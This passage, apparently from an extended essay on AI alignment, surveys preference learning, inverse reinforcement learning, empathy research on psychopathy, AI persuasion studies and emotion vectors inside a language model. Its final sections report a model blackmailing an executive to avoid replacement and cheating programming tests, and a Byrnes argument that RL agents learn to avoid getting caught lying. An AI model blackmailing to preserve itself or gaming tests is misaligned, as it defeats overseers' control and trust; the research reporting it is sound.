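Planning over a shorter period helps in this case. Over two months, calm beats outrage by 12 points to 11, but over three months, outrage leads by 20 to 18. Carroll and colleagues likewise found that adjusting an agent's planning horizon can partly reduce unwanted influence. This protection is unreliable because it depends on how quickly people change, and a short horizon also rules out help that takes a long time to produce benefits.

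Judging by a person's original tastes, as Hibbard's second agent does, would protect the news reader. But a tutor following the same rule would give up on a child who finds the piano dull today but would love it after two years of lessons. Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of what it means to serve someone whose preferences change, and found that each either encourages some undesirable influence or makes the machine too cautious. To choose between such definitions, designers have to decide which changes in a person are acceptable. They can't decide this from the person's reactions alone, because successful manipulation changes those too.

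## What observed choices can and cannot reveal about preferences

The value learner in the paperclip example could learn from the neighbours' complaints only because its designers had specified how likely people are to complain about things that matter to them. Models of assistance games make a similar assumption about how a person's actions depend on what she wants. Nobody has an accurate account of this relationship for real people, so a machine that learns preferences from behaviour has to rely on a rough one.

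### Working backwards from behaviour to reward

In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied inverse reinforcement learning. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that in this method, a machine observes an agent's behaviour and tries to infer the reward function behind it.

Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the problem more exactly. The input consists of the situations a person can be in, the actions open to her, the probability that each action leads to each new situation, and a record of what she did. The output is the reward function that best explains the record. To keep the search manageable, programmers often assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features,

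R(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + … + w_kφ_k(s, a),

and the machine looks for the weights. For a driver joining a motorway, one feature might be her speed relative to the traffic and another her distance from the car in front. In a well-known early application, researchers learned an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features from recorded helicopter flights. They then used the result to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

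Inferring the expert's goal lets a machine adapt when circumstances change, which merely copying the expert's behaviour does not. For example, if a bridge on a commuter's usual route closes, a program that has inferred that she wants a quick journey can work out a detour, even though it has never seen her take one.

Ng and Russell noticed that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, including one that gives zero reward for everything. Under that function, no action is better than any other, so whatever the commuter does is optimal. Their algorithm avoided this answer, which gives the observed behaviour no advantage over the alternatives, by searching for the reward function that gives it the largest advantage.

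Less extreme ambiguities remain. A commuter who drives along the river may like the view, or the river road may be the fastest. An observer can distinguish these explanations by watching her on a day when the river road is slow. If she always chooses optimally, watching her in enough different environments leaves only the zero point and scale of her rewards unknown. This is harmless because adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change which behaviour is best.

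### Choices that include mistakes

People don't always choose optimally, and most methods allow for this with a noisy-choice rule, also known as Boltzmann rationality:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value).

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she approaches perfect choice. When there are only two options, cake and fruit, the rule becomes

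P(cake) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(v_cake − v_fruit))).

With β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry rule, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. AI developers use it when they train language models on people's ratings.

Mistakes can be informative under this rule. Someone who takes the cake every day shows that she prefers it, but not by how much. If she takes it on 70 per cent of days, the rule also gives the strength of her preference. Chan, Critch and Dragan found in *Human irrationality* (2021) that irrational behaviour can make preferences harder to infer, but can also make them easier to infer if the observer knows what kind of irrationality is involved.

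For the person who takes cake 70 per cent of the time, the formula gives a value gap of ln(0.7 / 0.3) / β, or about 0.85 / β.

| Assumed β | Value of cake minus value of fruit | What the assumption means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | She usually picks what is better for her, with frequent slips |
| 2 | 0.42 | She picks more reliably, so the same choices imply a weaker preference |
| −1 | −0.85 | She tends to choose against her own interest |

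All three rows predict exactly 70 per cent. After 10,000 lunches the observer will know the percentage more precisely but will be no closer to knowing which row is right. Offering her more foods won't help either, because a negative β with her whole ranking reversed predicts every choice equally well.

The difference between the first two rows hardly matters for choosing her lunch, since cake comes first in both. It matters more if β varies with the kind of decision. Suppose she also picks one doctor over another 70 per cent of the time. If she judges desserts well, with β = 1, but can barely tell good doctors from bad ones, with β = 0.1, the gap in value between the doctors is 8.5 points, ten times the gap between the desserts. An observer who assumed β = 1 for both would conclude that she cares equally about the two decisions.

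### Why simplicity does not pick out the right explanation

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) generalised the problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is her reward function and p is a planner, the procedure that turns R into behaviour. The planner contains all her skill, bias and confusion. A pair is compatible with her behaviour π if p(R) = π.

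Their first theorem is almost trivial. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because one can define a planner that produces that behaviour regardless of the reward. A woman who always takes the cake could therefore want cake, fruit or something unrelated to food, depending on her planner.

The obvious reply is that scientists face this difficulty all the time and deal with it by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and found that several absurd pairs are about as simple as any compatible pair can be:

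- The person wants nothing, and her planner just outputs her actual behaviour.
- She gets one point for doing whatever she in fact does, and her planner takes the action with the most immediate reward.
- She loses one point for doing whatever she in fact does, and her planner takes the action with the least immediate reward.

Describing any of these three pairs takes little more than a description of her behaviour. No compatible pair can be much simpler, because applying its planner to its reward produces her behaviour, so a description of the pair is also a description of her behaviour.

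A more worrying alternative reverses the sign of every reward in the correct pair and alters the planner to reverse it again before planning. The behaviour is the same and the program is barely longer, so we can't use simplicity to tell what a person wants from its exact opposite. This extends the cake example with β = −1 to a whole life.

The proofs assume a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the correct pair is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. In support, they point to how detailed human biases are. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct account of a person would have to include such details and specify which parts of her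 behaviour are errors. The conjecture is plausible, but the result about reversed preferences doesn't depend on it.

The machine in this argument can already predict what the person would do in every situation, so watching her further adds no information, but its predictions don't determine what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann present this as a case of Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". Choosing a cautious policy doesn't solve the problem either. If the worst possible mistake would lose her 100 points, then whatever the machine does, some reward function compatible with her behaviour makes its policy lose her at least 50.

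Observed choices are also ambiguous when manipulation is involved. Suppose a woman buys a gadget after seeing a manipulative advertisement. She may be rational and now want the gadget, or her preferences may be unchanged and the advertisement overrode them. Both explanations predict the purchase, so a machine that learns only from purchases could conclude that the advertisement helped her.

### Assumptions that could settle the matter

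People often agree about what someone wants and when that person has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity that they didn't learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions because they concern which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. One example would be that people seldom work hard to bring about what they hate. This assumption would rule out the reversed pair, but no amount of watching people could establish it.

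One way to supply such assumptions is to look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house that almost certainly wins, but Bob is playing very confidently, and she calls. She may want the money and think, based on her cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win a large pot and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. The call is consistent with both rewards, even though they are exact opposites. An observer could tell them apart by her reasoning, because she calculates from the cards in the first case and from Bob's manner in the second. But the observer would need to know which part of her thinking represents the cards and which represents Bob, and working that out for a human brain is itself a hard problem.

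Armstrong developed the approach in a 2019 research agenda. It starts from partial preferences, the small comparisons people make inside their mental models, as when someone pictures two versions of a conversation and judges one worse. A machine would collect many of these, weight them, and combine them into a single utility function, using the person's preferences about her own preferences to help settle conflicts. The agenda makes the normative assumptions explicit. But it depends on reading mental models that people describe poorly, and different reasonable ways of combining the comparisons could give different utility functions.

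*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) favors assuming that people are resource-rational, meaning that they make sensible use of limited time, memory and attention. An observer who assumes this and sees a man walk to a closed café infers that he wanted coffee and hadn't checked the opening hours. The observer also gives more weight to decisions people have thought about for longer. Resource rationality makes a negative β unlikely, because a person would have to work out which dessert is better and then spend more effort choosing the other.

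Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say only that resource rationality may avoid the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann considered an earlier version, in which apparent biases were efficient in our ancestors' environments. They thought it extremely difficult to apply and objected that it roughly equates human goals with evolutionary fitness. The newer version avoids that objection because it concerns the time and effort that thinking takes today. It is still a normative assumption, though most people would probably accept it about their friends.

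### How far a slightly wrong model misleads

Even with good assumptions, a machine's model of a person will be partly wrong. Chan and colleagues simulated people with various biases and compared an observer that knew the bias with one that always used the noisy-choice rule. Using the wrong model made the observer's inferences worse by much more than changing the person's bias did. In one of their examples, a short-sighted person takes a path to a nearby reward because she cannot see a better one further away. An observer who assumes that she saw both concludes that she values the nearby reward nearly as much as the better one.

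An observer can also be wrong about which options the person had. If the canteen had sold out of cake, her choice of fruit is little evidence of her tastes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, cite earlier work by Rachel Freedman and colleagues showing that such mistakes can be catastrophic.

If small errors in a model of human behavior cause only small errors in the inferred reward, better psychology will steadily produce better value learners. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one result that challenges this condition and another that supports it. The first shows that, for any set of observations in which actions vary continuously, there could be a person who differs arbitrarily little from the observer's model but whose true reward is very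 far from the inferred one. This example is contrived, because the person behaves oddly at exactly the actions the observer recorded.

Their positive result bounds the average error in the reward:

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × D.

Here θ* describes the true reward, θ̃ describes the inferred reward, and D is the average divergence between the person's real behaviour and the model's predictions. Halving D halves the bound. The constant c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity, which roughly requires that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never leads her to choose vanilla. Hong and colleagues found that even a simple navigation problem can violate this assumption.

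They tested the idea in small grid worlds, where a simulated person could settle for a nearby waypoint worth 1 point or risk a longer journey past lava to a better goal. Each move had a 30 per cent chance of going in the wrong direction. Some simulated people underestimated this risk and others cared too little about the future. The observer's error about the reward rose with its error about the person, without sudden jumps.

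Hong and colleagues then recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the experimenters gradually changed the observer's model of the player from a near-perfect pilot to one more like these people, the observer's estimates of where they were trying to land became more accurate.

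This is encouraging evidence, but the observer was given the players' goal of landing on the pad and only had to infer a single number, the pad's position. The experimenters also improved the model by blending in the players' actual behaviour, whereas a psychologist's revisions can make a model less accurate.

Skalse and Abate reach a much more pessimistic conclusion, partly because they measure error differently. Hong and colleagues use the ordinary distance between reward parameters. By that measure, a reward of +0.01 for cake is very close to a reward of −0.01, even though the two lead to opposite choices. Skalse and Abate use a distance that runs from 0 to 1 and equals 0 only when two reward functions rank all possible behaviour in the same order.

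An error in β doesn't affect the result on this measure, because any positive β gives the same ranking, as the first two rows of the cake table illustrate. But if the observer is wrong by any amount about how much the person discounts the future, or about how her actions affect the world, the usual methods can't guarantee an error below 0.5.

An invented example shows how a small mistake about discounting can reverse a program's advice. A student can study today at a cost of 900 points and gain a benefit of 1,001 points tomorrow. She values tomorrow's points at 90 per cent of today's, so studying is worth 0.90 × 1,001 − 900 = 0.9 points, and by the noisy-choice rule with β = 1 she studies 71 per cent of the time. An observer who knows the cost but assumes a rate of 91 per cent infers a benefit of 900.9 / 0.91 = 990 points, which is 1.1 per cent too low. If a colleague later corrects the rate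 but keeps the inferred benefit, studying appears to be worth 0.90 × 990 − 900 = −9 points, and the program advises her to stop. This small error in the benefit is enough to reverse the advice because the discounted benefit exceeds the cost by only 0.9 points.

Some of the pessimism comes from the measure. A person who chooses cake 50.1 per cent of the time and one who chooses it 49.9 per cent of the time behave almost identically, but their preferences are opposite. The measure counts confusing them as the worst possible error, although neither would much mind getting the wrong dessert. Skalse and Abate also suggest that narrowing the set of candidate reward functions could remove some of the problem, if the set includes the true one. The experimenters knew that it did in Lunar Lander, but nobody knows how to draw up such a set for everything a person cares about.

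### Wanting, liking and saying

Real people sometimes choose against their own interests. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, describes a task called Less Is More, in which a child points to a tray with five treats or a tray with two and receives the treats from the other tray. Three-year-olds often point to the tray with five, even though they understand the rule, and so receive two. An observer who inferred their preferences from these choices would conclude that they prefer fewer treats.

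Sotala presumes that the children were not happy about this, though the researchers did not report their reactions. A look of disappointment would have suggested that the pointing was a failure of self-control.

He also draws on the neuroscientist Kent Berridge's distinction between wanting (roughly, appetite or craving) and liking (roughly, finding something pleasant). Different interventions can suppress one without the other. Rats usually reject intensely salty tastes, but when researchers deprive them of salt, they start to want it even before tasting it in that state and finding that they now like it. Choices follow wanting more closely than liking, so if someone can't stop eating crisps she no longer enjoys, her choices look like those of someone who loves crisps.

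Sotala proposes that a person's values are concepts she has come to associate with good or bad feelings, and that these feelings partly encode the brain's learned estimate of future reward. He would give liking more weight than wanting, but calls this a preliminary conjecture. This weighting helps with the crisps example, but is less convincing for a nurse who dislikes night shifts and works them because her patients need her.

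Asking people what they want avoids some of these problems but adds others. Their answers can change with the order of the questions, and people who have adapted to bad conditions may say they want little more. A machine could combine people's choices, statements and facial expressions, as Silver and Sutton's adjustable reward network would combine measurements and user reports. Researchers have extended the noisy-choice rule from actions to direct comparisons and speech.

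Suppose an observer thinks there is a 5 per cent probability that the third row of the cake table is correct and fruit is really better for the woman. Her choices leave that probability unchanged. Then she says she wishes she had taken the fruit. If people say this 60 per cent of the time when fruit was better for them and 10 per cent of the time when it wasn't, the probability rises to 24 per cent. She also looks unhappy after eating. If people look unhappy 50 per cent of the time when fruit was better for them and 10 per cent of the time when it wasn't, and the two signs are independent, the probability rises to 61 per cent.

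The extra evidence did what 10,000 lunches couldn't, but only because the observer assumed those percentages. If everyone in the office felt obliged to say they regretted eating cake, she would say so whether or not she had enjoyed it, and the remark would carry no information. Guilt might also cause both the remark and the unhappy look, so treating them as independent would overstate the evidence. Each new signal requires its own assumptions about how people's reactions relate to their welfare, and Armstrong and Mindermann's problem applies to those assumptions too.

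### Several people, one slice of cake

Differences in β that are harmless for one person matter when two people want the same thing. Suppose Anna and Ben each take cake over fruit 70 per cent of the time, and only one slice is left. If Anna's β is 1 and Ben's is 2, cake is worth 0.85 more than fruit to her and 0.42 more to him, so giving her the slice produces more total value. If their βs are swapped, Ben should have it. Their choices are the same in both cases, so observing those choices can't show who would benefit more.

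The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a group's decisions must maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities,

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + w_nU_n(x),

if the group and all its members follow the axioms of expected utility theory, hold the same beliefs, and the group always prefers what everyone in it prefers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe this as the usual theoretical argument for building AI to satisfy people's combined preferences. The theorem leaves the weights open. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, but equal weights mean little until someone has put Anna's and Ben's utilities on a common scale.

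Pooling many people's comparisons can produce odd results even without this difficulty. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that the standard way of training on such data amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option points for its place in every voter's ranking. Suppose three people in an office rank curry above pasta above salad, and two others rank pasta above salad above curry. With 2 points for first place and 1 for second, pasta beats curry by 7 to 6. If the canteen drops salad, which nobody ranked first, curry wins because three of the five prefer it to pasta. The winner therefore depends on which comparisons the data collectors chose to include.

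### Norms for a role, and the case for keeping preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think these difficulties come from treating preferences as basic. In their view, people construct preferences from reasons and values, and a ranking alone doesn't contain the reasons. Someone who chooses the cake has weighed taste against health, perhaps differently than she did last week. Sometimes people can't weigh the considerations at all. A person might have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a secure life in a country without political freedom. She may neither prefer one option nor consider them equal, and a utility function can't represent that.

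The reasons behind people's preferences matter most when circumstances are new. Sotala cites American law, which traditionally held that a landowner also owned the space above his land, to an indefinite height. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress made the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld the decision. Landowners' earlier choices could not have shown whether they would mind a plane passing far overhead, because predicting that would require knowing why they cared about the space above their roofs.

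Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should instead follow standards suited to its role, which the people it affects would negotiate. For a general assistant, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant, one that admits uncertainty about what its user wants, helps her think through a hard choice without pretending to know the answer, respects the values behind her requests, and refuses to harm other people for her. They argue that developers already do something like this. Companies that pay people to compare a language model's answers usually ask them which answer is more helpful or truthful, not which one they would personally enjoy.

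There is a good case for keeping preferences, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede some of it. They accept that a learned reward function is adequate for limited tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people willingly trade quality against cost. They also say an assistant would still have to learn each user's preferences. Several of their criticisms apply to utility functions rather than preferences in general, and they list alternatives that can represent someone who cannot rank two options, such as utilities that are ranges instead of single numbers.

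A defender of preferences can add that if people negotiate the norms for a role, they will argue for the norms they prefer, and those with more power may get their way. Deferring to what a person wants also protects her from experts who are sure they know better, a protection that people in care homes and prisons have often lacked. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could reply that respecting a person's wishes is itself one of the norms of a good assistant. That is true, but to follow that norm the assistant has to infer her wishes from her behaviour, which their proposal was meant to make less central.

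Norms are most helpful when the machine can wait for instructions. A waiter can serve a customer well by bringing the cake she orders and warning her if it contains nuts, without knowing whether she will regret it. A machine that manages her savings for 20 years will often have to act without instructions, and then it has to estimate what she would want, however scrupulously it follows norms.

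## Evidence on understanding without caring, in people and in language models

A savings program could predict its client's wishes perfectly and still not act on them. Research on people provides some evidence that someone can understand others without caring about them.

Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, which is knowing what another person thinks or feels, from affective empathy, which is being moved by it. A dentist uses cognitive empathy when she sees her patient gripping the armrest and concludes that he is frightened. If his fear makes her tense too, she also feels affective empathy. *Feeling, caring, knowing* (Jones, Happé and colleagues, 2010) compared boys with psychopathic tendencies and boys with autism on tasks testing both kinds of empathy, and reported different types of deficit in each group.

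Affective empathy is not the same as caring. A dentist who feels her patient's distress may rush the job to end her own discomfort, while a calm one may stay late to check that her patient is all right.

### Empathy on request

Psychopathy is a personality disorder marked by callousness, manipulation and a lack of remorse. In 2013, Harma Meffert and colleagues compared 18 psychopathic offenders with 26 control subjects using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures brain activity through changes in blood flow. Participants watched videos of emotional interactions between hands, including some of a hand being hurt. They also experienced similar interactions themselves, so the experimenters could check whether the brain regions involved in feeling these interactions also responded to watching them.

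When the participants only watched the clips, these regions responded less strongly in the offenders than in the controls. When the experimenters told participants to feel with the people in the clips, the difference was much smaller. The offenders could apparently produce something like a shared response, but did so less readily when they weren't asked to. A review, *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals*, calls this interpretation somewhat speculative because the findings are only about brain activity. A stronger response in the scanner also doesn't show that an offender would treat anyone better.

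*Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* raises a related objection to much of the earlier research. In most experiments, participants only looked at pictures or listened to noises while researchers recorded their reactions. The results show that psychopathic people do not respond normally, but not that they are unable to. They may pay less attention to emotional material or be less motivated to respond to it.

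Asking does not always work, however. In *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013) showed 121 incarcerated men pictures of bodily harm and had them imagine it happening to themselves or to another person. In the highly psychopathic men, imagining their own pain activated the regions that usually respond to pain, but imagining someone else's did not. According to *A Systematic Literature Review of Neuroimaging of Psychopathic Traits*, imagining another person's pain also raised activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward. The men may have enjoyed the thought, but a scan cannot establish that, because the region also responds to other things. The two experiments used different scenes and instructions, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Feeling with somebody may take more effort than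 imagining an injury to them.

Drayton, Santos and Baskin-Sommers (2018), in *Psychopaths fail to automatically take the perspective of others*, looked for a similar gap in thinking, using a task in which a cartoon figure stands in a room with dots on the walls. When asked how many dots they can see, most people answer a little more slowly if the figure can see only some of the dots than if it can see them all, which suggests that they register its view without meaning to. Psychopathic offenders slowed down less, although they could take the figure's perspective when the task required it.

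*Thinking about Others' Minds*, a study of boys with conduct problems, interprets this to mean that people with psychopathy can take another person's perspective when it helps them achieve a goal and ignore it when it doesn't. That would explain how a swindler can know exactly what his victim hopes for without ever thinking about her disappointment. But researchers disagree about what the dot task measures. *A review of level-1 visual perspective-taking* explains that the figure may draw participants' attention to one wall, as an arrow would, without their tracking what it sees.

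Other findings make it harder to describe psychopathy as perfect understanding without feeling. *Psychopathy linked to fear-specific reductions in brain activity when taking another's perspective*, from the University of Wisconsin-Madison, reports reduced brain activity when psychopathic people take the perspective of someone who is afraid, so their cognitive empathy may have gaps too. In *Neural responses to morally laden interactions in female inmates with psychopathy*, women with high psychopathy scores judged social interactions as accurately as other inmates did, and their amygdala, a region important for emotion, did not respond significantly less. However, coordination was weaker across their brain networks for emotion and social understanding.

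Autism is a useful comparison because it can also involve unusual responses to other people's feelings but does not make people markedly antisocial or violent. *Aberrant motor contagion of emotions in psychopathy and high-functioning autism* reports brain scans of 19 psychopathic offenders, 20 autistic men and 19 controls, taken while they saw emotional faces or heard laughter and crying. The offenders' movement and touch areas responded more weakly to almost every expression, while the autistic men showed milder changes that depended on the emotion. In *Reply* (2014), a response to critics of the 2013 study, Keysers, Meffert and Gazzola acknowledged evidence that autistic people's responses can also become relatively normal under instruction. A response that appears only on request is therefore not enough to explain callousness.

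*Reduced harm aversion relates to antisocial behaviors and orbitofrontal atrophy* examined harmful choices more directly, in people with dementia. Patients who were less averse to harming others in an experimental task had more callous and unemotional traits. They also tended to be less averse to harming themselves, though this relationship was weaker. Some of the effect may therefore have been general indifference to harm rather than a specific loss of concern for others.

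These studies make it hard to argue that any mind able to predict suffering must be moved by it. They also suggest that when a tester asks an AI system what a grieving widow feels, a good answer shows only what the system can do on request. To find out whether it takes her grief into account unprompted, the tester would have to give it another task, such as selling her a funeral, and see what it does. But the studies don't show how often machines will combine understanding with indifference, because psychopathic offenders, unlike machines, have human bodies, human fears and childhoods among people, and because prison samples mostly include people whose behaviour got them caught.

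### Byrnes on social instincts and imitation

Byrnes thinks evolution gave people social instincts that keep most of them from being callous. On this hypothesis, part of the brain's innate reward function makes other people's feelings matter to us, and the values we learn later grow from it. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), Byrnes (2026) argues that a reinforcement learning agent without anything similar would be callous by default.

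He starts from the fact that an AI able to run an innovative company for years could not be choosing its actions at random. He sees only two explanations that work in practice for how it finds the right ones. In the first, which he calls consequentialism, the AI wants certain outcomes and searches for actions that will bring them about. In the second, imitative learning, it predicts what a skilled person would do and does the same.

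Reinforcement learning agents search for actions that score well, and a good search finds all of them, including the ones the designers would hate. Byrnes writes that such algorithms turn "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying". Suppose a sales agent earns 10 points for each sale and loses 50 whenever a customer discovers a lie. Honesty leads to a sale 40 per cent of the time and lying 90 per cent of the time, while customers discover one lie in 20. Honesty averages 4 points and lying averages 9 − 2.5 = 6.5, so the agent lies. If the agent also lost 5 points for every lie, discovered or not, lying would average only 1.5 points and the agent would be honest. A social instinct could have this effect in people, but nobody knows how to write a reward that reliably produces it in a machine, for the reasons Byrnes gave in his critique of Silver and Sutton.

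He is less worried about today's language models because he thinks they get nearly all their abilities, as well as their friendly manner, by imitating human writing. A model that has learned to predict the next word in a text can write the word it predicts. A human brain can't turn predictions into speech this directly, because it predicts what a friend will say as sounds but has to send commands to the larynx to say the same words. Most of the people whose writing the model imitates are not ruthless, so the model isn't either.

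Byrnes doesn't expect this protection to last. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years and asks whether they would invent new sciences, as humanity did without outside help. He doubts that today's models could. He argues that a modified version capable of this would have to keep updating its own parameters, and would need a test based on results to decide which new ideas to keep. In his view, enough of these updates would override whatever decency the models had learned from human text.

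One commenter replied that human inventors also pursue results, but their social instincts keep them from being ruthless, so a model that imitated people well enough might copy their restraint along with the whole process of invention. Byrnes answered that a language model can imitate a person before and after a month of studying a branch of mathematics, but can't imitate how that person learns well enough to apply the same learning process to a subject nobody has invented yet.

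Another commenter suggested that developers could keep training a model's character while it learns other things, and that the model could check its new behaviour against the values it already has. People do something similar when they interpret experience in light of their existing values and so strengthen them. The commenter put the chance that this would produce "nice AIs" above 50 per cent, but was less confident about superintelligence. This weakens Byrnes's argument, because later training swamps the original decency only if developers stop renewing it. Reserving one update in ten for character would keep its share of training from shrinking, but a tenth might still be too little if the other updates rewarded successful lies.

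Commenters also objected that reinforcement learning makes up a growing part of language model training, and that Byrnes had not shown that his two explanations were the only ones. He acknowledges that his claim about where the models get their abilities is not obvious. The research on psychopathy is compatible with his hypothesis about social rewards, but a lack of attention to other people could also produce many of the same results.

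### Persuasion as evidence of understanding

If language models have absorbed an understanding of people from human text, that understanding might show in how well they persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. As a baseline, other participants chatted with an AI about something non-political.

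The AI systems moved opinions by about 13 points relative to the baseline, compared with 4.7 for members of the public and 7.2 for the winners of a large persuasion tournament. A group of 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 points, although they had chosen and researched the issues. In later experiments, professional canvassers moved opinions by 6.9 points, and debaters who had practised against the AI and seen what it would have written in their place were still 4.1 points behind it.

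The AI's advantage seems to have come from the volume of information it provided rather than from extraordinary insight into people. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to roughly human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12, and the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very closely across both people and machines. The experimenters had also instructed the AI to persuade by providing information, so we can't tell from these experiments how well it would have done by working out what each person cared about.

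Studies of messages tailored to individuals have produced mixed results. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one study in which AI messages matched to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, and another in which personalisation had only small effects. A model needs some understanding of people to answer their objections, but persuasion scores are a poor measure of how much it has.

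The same experiments provide better evidence about the outward appearance of caring. In the last experiment, people who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional fundraiser could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers by 6.6 pence. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic, although the experimenters had told it to pursue donations using facts about the charity's impact. In the conversations about policy, people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the proportion of its claims that were false (r = 0.05). People's impressions are therefore weak evidence that a conversation partner is honest and sympathetic.

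When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate about four and a half months later.

### Emotion concepts inside a language model

Persuasion experiments measure a model's words and their effects, but researchers have to look inside a model to find out whether representations of emotion affect what it does. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic.

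The researchers listed 171 words for emotions and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, in which a character felt the emotion but the text never named it. They recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. To find a pattern for "desperate", they averaged the activations across the stories about desperate characters and subtracted the average for all the emotions. They also removed patterns common in neutral text. The result is a vector, or direction, and researchers can measure how strongly the model's activations point along it at any moment.

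These vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a cheerful user reports that he has taken Tylenol, a painkiller that is dangerous in large doses, and wants help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active in the model's later layers. The user sounded equally happy in both versions, so the vector was responding to the danger rather than the mood he expressed.

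Researchers can also steer a model by adding a vector to its activations as it runs. In one experiment, the model played an email assistant that learns it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. In another, it had to write a program that added up lists of numbers faster than any honest method could, but the program could pass the tests by exploiting a pattern in the lists. The table shows how steering at a strength of 5 per cent of the activations' usual size changed the model's behaviour.

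| Steering | Blackmailed the executive | Cheated on the programming task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

The blackmail test used an early version of the model because the final one too often recognised that it was being tested. Steering affected cheating on more than one task. Across seven impossible programming tasks, the cheating rate rose from about 5 per cent under strong steering away from "desperate" to about 70 per cent under equally strong steering towards it. Steering also changed which activities the model said it preferred, with "blissful" making an activity more attractive and "hostile" making it less so.

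This is strong evidence that representations of emotion can drive behavior, but weaker evidence of how much they normally do, because steering is an artificial disturbance. Without steering, the "desperate" vector was more active on prompts that led to more blackmail, which suggests that it also plays some part in ordinary operation, alongside other causes. In one steered run, the model cheated on the programming task with no sign of desperation in its writing, so someone who read only the text would have missed the cause. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that none of this shows the model feels anything.

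### The user's distress and the model's own state

A model can represent the user's feelings without this affecting how it treats her, like the clip counter's prediction that distressed neighbours might close the factory. Sofroniew and colleagues distinguished this kind of representation from the one that shapes the reply. They wrote eight messages in which the user's mood differed from the mood expected in the reply, such as one from a user who cheerfully plans to drive all night without sleep. The emotion vectors at the end of the user's message were only weakly correlated with those just before the model's reply (r = 0.11), and the vectors just before the reply predicted its tone much better than the earlier ones did.

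They then generated dialogues in which the two speakers' emotions varied independently. The model used one set of directions for the current speaker's emotions and another, nearly unrelated set for the other speaker's. It used the same two sets whether the speakers were the user and Claude or two invented characters. The researchers looked for a lasting emotional state specific to Claude and did not find one, though they could not rule one out.

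The vectors used in the steering experiments closely resemble those for the current speaker's emotions. The experiments therefore show that a model behaves differently when it writes as a desperate character, but not that it helps a desperate user for her own sake. Two findings hint at a link between the other person's emotions and the speaker's. The directions for the other person's emotions partly reflected how the speaker might react to them, and the "loving" vector became more active just before Claude's reply, whatever the user's mood.

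But a loving state can make a model less helpful to the user. One user wrote that their paintings predicted disasters and that they were now scared to paint. Without steering, Claude suggested coincidence, proposed a test with dates and witnesses, and recommended talking to someone about the anxiety. With strong steering towards "loving", it called the paintings a profound gift and encouraged the user to paint with intention. Someone who wanted the user to be well would choose the unsteered reply.

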